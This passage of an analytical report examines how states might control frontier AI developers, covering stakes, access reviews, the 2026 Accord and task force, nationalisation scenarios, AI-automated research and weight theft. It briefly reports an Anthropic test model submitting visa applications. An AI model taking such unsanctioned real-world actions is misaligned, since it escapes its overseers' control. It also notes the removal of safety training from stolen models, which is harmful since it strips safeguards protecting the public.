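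In October Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for the public good, which the company will set up itself, subject to shareholders' approval. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The government would get no money or votes from the fund. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead, and promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, which would cost about $10.7 billion.

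In late November, Trump was still interested in government stakes in companies. According to CBS News, he said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The worry is reasonable because the government decides which chips Nvidia may export, so it knows in advance about decisions that could move the share price.

India's possible stake in Sarvam would be small, but Kalash considers it a new principle that the public can ask for shares in return when a company builds its models with public compute. The same principle would give the US government little leverage, because frontier developers there rent or own their chips and don't need the government's.

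### Owner and regulator

The usual objection to such stakes is that the government also makes the rules for the companies it partly owns. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the state is supposed to be a neutral referee, but may favour companies in which it has a stake over their competitors. He also objects that the administration acquired its stakes without Congress. Earlier governments took stakes usually in a war or crisis and with legislators' approval, as in the bank rescues of 2008.

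Kalash, who favours limited public stakes, accepts that the conflict exists and proposes ways to limit it. The shares should carry few or no votes, and any board seats should go to independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate. A separate fund should hold the shares, so that the ministry that regulates or buys AI has no part in managing them. The company should get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in public contracts and no promise of a rescue.

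If the government's shares carry no votes, officials cannot run the company through its shareholders' meeting, but they still have a financial reason to regulate it leniently. If a new safety rule cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $6.5 billion. The separate fund deals with this conflict better, because the officials writing the rule would not be responsible for the loss. The conflict is also not entirely new, since the US government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax and so gains when the companies it regulates do well.

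If the government took 5 per cent of every leading developer, as OpenAI reportedly suggested, it would not be tempted to favour one of them. It would also have an interest in protecting all of them against newcomers and free open-weight models. None of these safeguards addresses how the Intel deal came about. A president publicly attacked the company's chief executive, then proposed that the company sell shares to the government.

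### Who may use a new model

Access to models became a security question in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI ran a comparable programme, Daybreak, and at that stage the companies decided who took part.

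On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on these models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

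The government went further over the next two months. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to approved users for its first two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access by early August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

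In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, based on two anonymous sources, that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same dispute, reporting that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval, while the White House called participation voluntary. Both accounts could be true, because a company may be free to release a model to the public whenever it likes and still need officials' agreement on who gets it early.

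The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It then told a handful of companies at a meeting that it would not publish the document. Some in the industry feared that companies not at the meeting would not take part in the reviews because they knew too little about them (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret a month later. Most of what outsiders know comes from a leak to Axios, which The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises. According to the leak, the reviews cover closed models and exempt open-weight ones, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of a model during the 30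 days. If that is right, a review can also delay the model's successor, since developers use their best models to write code for the next ones.

In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, uses a similar label in its title. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access its testing depends on.

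Under a true licensing system, a company needs permission to sell its product. No American law requires that for AI models, and De Mooy notes that the government can't force developers to hand over a model for review unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. But the 19-day shutdown showed every developer that the government could take its models off the market. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may well prefer a month's review to the risk of a shutdown. So "de facto licensing" seems a fair description for closed models with strong cyber abilities, but it doesn't fit open-weight models.

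De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, and objects mainly to the lack of rules. Export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its testing methods secret. She wants the same for AI, along with written reasons for decisions, a right of appeal, and automatic permission to release a model when the time for review runs out. Without these, companies depend on their relations with whoever is in office, which gives officials more influence than a published rule would.

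Cheng was right that security worries would give states control without ownership. But he expected the pressure to build step by step, whereas the voluntary order and the shutdown of a leading company's models came within weeks of each other.

### The Accord and the Force

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the industry's compute, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary. Signatories are supposed to monitor their models during training, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent committee to receive the team's reports. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but companies that ignore it face no legal penalty.

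Five days later he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton is in charge, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

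The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals). The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account.

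According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies agreed on 3 December to deadlines for the Accord. They are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting. These commitments are modest, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

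Formally, the Accord and the Force give the government information but no power to stop anything. But the Force's leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission enforces competition and consumer law, and Michael took part in shutting Anthropic out of military work. The Justice Department also has its own task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company therefore has good reason to comply with a request from the Force, whether or not the law requires it.

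### China's tools

China has used small shareholdings, travel limits and approvals to control private technology companies for longer than the United States has. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which is best known for TikTok but is also one of China's leading AI developers. The Financial Times reported a similar 1 per cent stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. In percentage terms, these stakes are a tenth the size of Washington's in Intel, but the ByteDance deal also let the state-owned buyer appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state was mainly interested in both companies as publishers of news and video when it took the stakes, and there is little public evidence that it has used its holdings to direct AI research.

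Chinese authorities also restrict AI specialists' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Neither report has official confirmation. If they are accurate, China can use travel restrictions to keep tacit knowledge in the country, while American law mostly prevents Washington from doing the same. However, a researcher who can't travel may still work without enthusiasm or change employers at home.

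Since August 2023, China has formally required companies that offer its public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Content must reflect "core socialist values", so developers train their chatbots to avoid forbidden political subjects. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. Unlike the American framework, which is secret, the Chinese rules are published, but broad terms such as "core socialist values" leave Chinese officials a great deal of discretion too.

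The state can also block sales abroad. In 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the technologies that companies need a licence to export. In January 2026, its commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents, complied with China's export and investment rules, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

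### What each lever brings

The table ranks the levers roughly by how much control they give the state.

| Lever | Revenue | Veto | Use of models | Direction of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access reviews backed by export controls (US) | None | Strong, over availability and early users | Up to 30 days before other partners | None |
| Model approval and export licences (China) | None | Strong, over public services and foreign sales | None | Some, through content rules |
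| Golden share or board seat (both) | Little | Over specified decisions, or one vote on the board | None | Possible, but little evidence |
| Travel limits (China) | None | Over where staff go | None | None |
| Accord and Force (US) | None | None in law | None | Slight, towards safety work |
| Passive shares (US) | Potentially large | Little or none | None | None |

Passive shares would rank first by revenue, but the government gets cash only when the company pays dividends or the government sells its shares, and a fast-growing AI company is more likely to spend its profits on compute than to pay dividends. A government that mainly wants to use models gets more from an ordinary purchase contract than from any lever in the table, if it can accept the seller's terms.

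American officials can delay a model, choose some of its first users and ask for better safety controls, but the company still decides what to work on next and how to divide its chips and researchers between projects. China's content rules control more of how developers train their models, mostly to prevent certain answers. A government that wanted a frontier developer to put its best team on a military model would have to pay for the work or try to compel it.

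## Would a seized AI company stay at the frontier?

Suppose the US government stops relying on influence and takes over a frontier AI developer under a new act of Congress. It would then own some of the best models in the world, but it would have to keep the company working to get the next one.

### What the state holds on the first day

The government would get the weights of every model the company has trained, including those it has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models in early November 2026, from training runs that ended between July and October. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes them as better than anything the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The government would also get the training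 code, the datasets and the records of failed experiments.

A government that seized Google or SpaceXAI would also get very large data centres, but one that seized Anthropic would mostly get contracts with cloud companies and the duty to pay them. jhallard estimates that leading developers have each committed to buying billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

Chips in the United States would probably stay there. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing export controls to stop a company from moving large numbers of chips abroad, and other laws to block the payments a move would require. So a developer that expected a takeover could not simply relocate.

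A seized company's employees could leave, since American law gives the government almost no way to keep them at work. The government has more influence over researchers on work visas, because it decides whose visas to renew and how quickly. These researchers are a meaningful share of the staff, according to jhallard. But a visa often depends on a particular job, so a researcher who resigns may have to leave the country and might then join a foreign developer.

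Investors would receive compensation and would not have to invest again. Customers could let their contracts expire, and foreign customers might not want to send their data to a company that the US government owns. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if it lost half its revenue, the government would have to find about $34 billion a year to replace it.

A seized company would also need foreign suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the memory those chips use. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be unlikely to cut off an American state developer.

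### A former insider's scenario

jhallard, the former insider, describes what might follow. The scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and jhallard expects many of the details to be wrong. It starts from the real dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 and invents the rest.

In the scenario, the government wins access to an existing model on its own terms. It then finds that a newer model itself refuses some requests because Anthropic trained it to. After a legal fight, the government compels Anthropic to train a version without these refusals.

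Work begins to slow. Employees don't go on strike, but they stop working late, write to each other more formally and document their decisions to protect themselves. The company delivers the new version, but takes twice as long as usual.

Then important researchers leave, perhaps three or four in a month. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to go first. The order affects their work most directly, and many are rich enough to give up their shares. Their teams have to reorganise, and their replacements have to learn fragile systems that nobody fully documented, which also delays other projects.

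Investors now worry that the state might requisition what they have paid for. They value the company less, so it raises less money and has trouble paying for the compute it has promised to buy, even though the government has not seized any GPUs. The company's collapse would also hurt the cloud companies, so the government guarantees its debts and asks for board seats, regular reports and more classified work in return. Security clearances then divide the staff, because some are no longer allowed to discuss their work with others.

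The employees' shares have lost value by now, so people who joined for the money leave too. Customers notice the product is falling behind and switch to competitors, so the company loses revenue and the usage data it learned from. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The funding step in jhallard's argument looks weaker now than when it was written. Anthropic's value more than tripled between February, when the Pentagon threatened the company, and November, when it listed on the stock market. Investors might react differently to a real order, since the Pentagon never took control of Anthropic's weights or staff. But in an outright takeover the state would own the company, and the United States could afford to pay for the compute.

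The scenario therefore depends mainly on people. jhallard's best evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet by early 2026 had not rejoined the leading American developers. If Meta could not hire an effective team with that much money, a government would have trouble replacing one it had driven away. But Meta is only one case, and its problems may have had other causes.

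A government might also notice the damage late. jhallard points out that officials can see a company's benchmark results and whether it follows the rules, but can't easily see how fast its researchers turn ideas into models. The company could slow down for months before a disappointing model made the problem obvious.

### How fast a seized model ages

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale, even if they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains the method. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This section assumes that the best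 score rises by 15 points a year and that the best open-weight models are four months behind the frontier.

On the day of the seizure, the company's best model is level with the frontier. The best open-weight model is behind by

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

If the seized company stops improving its model, open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up after four months. After a year, the seized model is 15 points behind the frontier and 10 points behind the best open-weight model.

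A seized company would probably slow down rather than stop. If *s* is its speed as a fraction of the frontier's, then

months until open-weight models catch up = 4 ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Speed of the seized company | Points behind the frontier after a year | Open-weight models catch up after |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 15 | 4 months |
| Half the frontier's speed | 7.5 | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 3.75 | 16 months |
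| Nine-tenths | 1.5 | 40 months |

A moderate slowdown would thus leave the government with a useful model for more than a year. This estimate depends on the assumed lag. In early 2026, jhallard put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months. If open-weight models lagged by the same amount, they would need seven months to catch up with a model that had stopped improving, and 14 months to catch up with one improving at half speed.

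Open-weight developers might also slow down, because some of them rely on distillation and the seized company might stop selling access to its models. The frontier could slow too. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training a new Claude model until January 2027 (Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026)). Amodei proposed that every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a more powerful model to build the next generation. If they all did, a seized model would become outdated more slowly.

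An ageing model does not get worse at what it already does. jhallard accepts that for some military work reliability matters more than having the newest model. Falling behind does more harm in fields such as cyberwarfare, where a small advantage can decide the outcome and a potential enemy could soon download a model just as good.

### Earlier takeovers

No government has taken over a frontier AI developer, but in some other changes of control, the new controllers needed the existing workforce to carry on. Output figures in the table are approximate.

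| Case | What the new controllers took | Who stayed | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The board dismissed the chief executive | Almost everyone, though most threatened to leave | Services kept running; five days is too short to judge research |
| US railways, 1917–20 | Operation of the main lines | Most managers and workers | Freight: 398bn ton-miles in 1917, 409bn in 1918, 367bn in 1919 |
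| US telephones, 1918–19 | Operation of the network | Most managers and staff | Telephones in use: 11.7m in 1917, 12.7m in 1919 |
| North American Aviation, 1941 | An aircraft factory, for about three weeks | Managers and most of the strikers | A strike had stopped production; it resumed within days |
| US coal mines, 1943 | Most of the country's mines | Managers and miners, who struck again | Soft coal: 583m tons in 1942, 590m in 1943 |
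| Venezuela's oil company, 2003 | Nothing new; the state already owned it | About 60 per cent of staff | 3m barrels a day before a strike, under 1m in January 2003, 2.5m by the end of the year |
| Nexperia, 2025 | A veto over company decisions; a court suspended the chief executive | European staff; the Chinese branch broke away | No reliable total; exports from China stopped for weeks |

OpenAI is the only AI developer in the table. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. The board had the legal power to choose the company's leader, but could not use it against nearly the whole staff, and it gave way on the fifth day.

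The letter is weaker evidence of what staff would do after a government takeover. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they risked little by signing. A planned share sale also gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back, and hardly anyone had to carry out the threat. Employees of a nationalised company could make a similar threat only if another company was willing to hire them. A government could discourage such hiring by pressuring competitors or by taking over several developers at once. Researchers with enough money could still retire, start a company or go abroad.

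The railways are a better example of a successful takeover. In December 1917 President Wilson put the main lines under a federal administration because congestion was holding up war supplies. The administration paid the owners a guaranteed rent, kept most of the operating managers and raised wages. Freight traffic increased slightly in 1918 and fell in 1919, after the war. The government lost more than $1 billion before it returned the lines in March 1920. The Post Office ran the telephone network for a year with the companies' managers, and the number of telephones kept growing. In April 1919 several thousand telephone operators in New England went on strike and cut off most of the region's service for about six days, until they won a raise.

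During the Second World War, the US government seized dozens of factories and mines, mostly to end labour disputes. Soldiers opened the gates at North American Aviation in California in June 1941, and most of the strikers soon returned. President Roosevelt seized the coal mines in May 1943, but the miners stopped work several more times and returned for good only after the government agreed in November to better pay. Annual coal output still rose a little, so the government could tolerate these interruptions.

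Managers could also refuse to cooperate. In 1942 the Army seized the plant of S.A. Woods, a Boston munitions maker, because its owners would not follow a ruling in a labour dispute, and brought in another manufacturer to run it. Making shells was a standard process, so a competent outsider could take over. The closest equivalent for AI would be handing a seized company to a competing developer. jhallard thinks that a competitor could quickly use the chips but would struggle with methods designed for a different model architecture, and that much of the most valuable knowledge would not transfer at all.

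Venezuela shows what can happen when a state fully owns a company but loses much of its staff. The government nationalised the oil industry in 1976 and kept most of the foreign companies' Venezuelan employees. By the late 1990s, production exceeded 3 million barrels a day. In December 2002, much of the staff of the state oil company, PDVSA, joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, including many engineers and geologists. Outside estimates put production at about 2.5 million barrels a day by the end of 2003, though the government claimed more.

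PDVSA lost about two-fifths of its workforce but recovered about four-fifths of its production within a year. Existing wells needed fewer experts than the company had employed. Output then declined, to about half a million barrels a day in 2020. The dismissals contributed to this, as did low investment, political interference, the fall in the oil price in 2014 and American sanctions. The early recovery is like an AI developer continuing to serve its existing models after an exodus of staff. Building the next model is more like finding and developing new oilfields, which PDVSA did badly.

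At Nexperia, the trouble came from another government, China's. Soon after the Dutch minister's order of 30 September 2025, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all the shares under independent control. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's factories there, which packaged about 70 per cent of its finished chips. The Chinese branch told employees to ignore instructions from headquarters, and headquarters stopped sending it silicon wafers. Honda had to cut car production in North America. China began to allow some exports in November, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November, but headquarters and the Chinese branch remained in conflict.

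The United States would be less exposed than the Netherlands, because the main American developers do most of their training at home. A developer with large data centres in another country could still lose them if that country's government objected to the takeover.

In most of these cases, production continued when people stayed or when the government could offer them something they wanted. But railways, telephones, aircraft and coal were established products, so the government mostly needed workers to repeat what they had done the month before. A frontier AI developer has to keep finding better methods than its competitors. Telephone research might have suffered under a longer federal takeover, but the takeover lasted only one year, which was too short to tell.

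### When AI does more of the research

jhallard gives the best reply to the scenario in the same essay. The scenario assumes that developers depend on researchers who can walk out, and developers are trying to automate those researchers' work. jhallard expects support, operations and finance jobs to go first and software engineering next. Nobody knows whether AI can replace the core researchers, and perhaps the last 50 people will keep their bargaining power indefinitely. But a company run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier to control than one that needs 200 irreplaceable people. Governments know how to put pressure on executives, whom they can replace or hold personally liable.

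Anthropic's figures suggest this change has begun. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

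Anthropic calculates this share itself from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure such work and that using AI to rate work done by AI is risky. The figure does not mean that the company could do without 26 per cent of its researchers, because the remaining tasks may need the same people.

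OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration* estimated that AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

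OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team that lost two-fifths of its members but kept its agents would do about as well as the full team without them. It would still do worse than a full team with agents, which is what a seized company's rivals would have. The survey asked about losing headcount in general, not the best people.

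Those people still seem to matter most for ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with every important idea they named in the company's two latest models. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with an AI agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

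Anthropic's hiring also suggests that it still needs people. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Yet Anthropic's headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. But revenue grew far faster, so the company needed fewer people per dollar of revenue, and many of the new employees may not be researchers.

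The best outside check comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express, it found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the capabilities index. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the overall speed-up, 80,000 Hours reports.

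However, outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

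Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared that it had passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic can count expected as well as observed progress. It said its decision rests on "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold (METR 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

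Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for its share sale, so it had a reason to make its research look fast. It also had a reason to be cautious, because it had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and uses little from Anthropic because it has not published figures in the same detail. If he is right, a government would need willing researchers for longer than the benchmark trends imply.

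A government that seized a frontier developer in late 2026 would still need many of its researchers, especially those who choose what to try next. If AI took over that work too, having the weights would bring the state much closer to being able to build successor models. The developer would depend more on compute, which a state can seize, and less on people, whom it can't force to stay. In October, OpenAI's median researcher already used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices.

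Faster research also means that a company falls further behind when its work is interrupted. If it stands still for three months after a seizure, it falls about 4 points behind at a pace of 15 points a year, and 7.5 points behind at twice that pace. A government therefore has to weigh needing fewer people later against losing more ground if the takeover goes badly.

This gives a government a reason to leave AI companies alone until the companies depend less on staff who might quit. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it could eventually give the state control of a company still at or near the frontier, but also thinks political incentives favour acting sooner, while the researchers are still hard to replace.

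## Could a state take frontier AI from another country?

A government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot nationalise one. It could instead try to steal a foreign model's weights or the methods behind them, train its own models on that model's answers, or send soldiers to seize chip factories and data centres.

### Stealing weights

Weights are easy to move because they are only a file. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up

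10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

which fits on a portable drive. The owner keeps the original, so nothing goes missing.

To run the model, the thief must load its weights into the memory of AI chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, and about 16 is more realistic because the text being processed also takes up memory. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply that Chinese customers had roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One per cent of those would run about 600 copies of the model at once, which is plenty for analysing intelligence or hunting for software flaws. The chip shortage that holds back Chinese training would therefore do little to stop the Chinese state from using a stolen model.

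In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) warns that someone who stole a model could also remove its safety training. But the stolen model would become outdated, just as a seized one would.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. These levels are the usual measure of how well a company protects its weights.

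| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
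| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

A 2024 RAND report lists 38 kinds of attack, from simple deception of staff to a military takeover. It estimates that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. These figures are expert judgements, not measured success rates.

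In the newest assessment, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were at or just below SL3, the middle of the scale. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies. She called their protection "well below what you need" against a state like China.

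Other evidence supports this. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said no leading developer had reached the level required (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, also put the companies at roughly SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If these estimates are comparable, the companies' security has improved only slightly in a year and a half, while their models have become much more valuable to steal.

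RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security measures for reaching SL3 and estimates that a developer could adopt them within six to 12 months. SL5 is much harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to disconnect the whole training network from the outside world and keep the weights in isolated enclaves inside it. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave. At one megabit a second, for example, a terabyte would take about three months to get out, which would give guards time to notice.

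Such limits would also hinder research. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limits might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. The buildings and chips take years to plan, so the team aims only for companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Rosen expects stronger protection to slow companies down, which gives each of them a reason to wait for its competitors to go first.

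### Is China already stealing weights?

In December 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said it "seems entirely possible that the Chinese government can and is stealing model weights" from American companies. He added that this would, in a sense, give China more access to frontier models than the US government has.

The security assessments make it plausible that China can steal weights, but the claim that it is doing so is conjecture. Wiblin offers no evidence for it, and no theft of a leading American developer's weights has been publicly confirmed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) raises the possibility that classified information about Chinese access to Anthropic's Mythos contributed to the government's restrictions on a related model in June, but considers it unlikely to have been the main reason.

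The best-documented breach involving Mythos was much less serious than theft of the weights. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to access Anthropic's models, and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took weights or reached Anthropic's core network, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

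The public does not know whether China has stolen any model weights. The lack of a confirmed case proves little, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never find out. Chinese companies' heavy use of distillation is weak evidence against theft, since they would have less need to copy a model's answers if they had its weights. But the Chinese state could keep stolen models for its intelligence services, partly because sharing them with companies would make discovery more likely.

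### Stealing designs and know-how

Stolen methods can improve every model a state builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A state that stole the idea before it was published would have gained no model, but it could have made every later language model it built easier to use.

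Better methods also reduce the need for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, stealing methods 16 months ahead of one's own would be worth as much as four times the compute:

2^(16 ÷ 8) = 4

Even that might not be enough for China's DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If better methods made each chip as useful as four, the 16,000 would do the work of 64,000, less than a third of what he wanted.

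Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and conversations, and a valuable idea may take only a few sentences to explain. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought leaks through people were highly feasible even for weak attackers. The main defence is to let each employee know only part of the work, but researchers make faster progress when they can discuss all of it. Thiergart thinks the strict separation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

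Courts have punished some thefts of this kind. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files described how to build the machines used to train AI models, not the models. As far as is publicly known, his company never built a comparable machine.

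A South Korean case shows a more effective form of transfer. In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer. He had joined CXMT, and prosecutors said he had recruited about 20 other engineers. CXMT therefore got people who could explain the stolen documents, and it already had a factory to use them in. It has since become China's leading maker of this type of memory, though it also had large state subsidies and spent years on its own research.

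### Distillation

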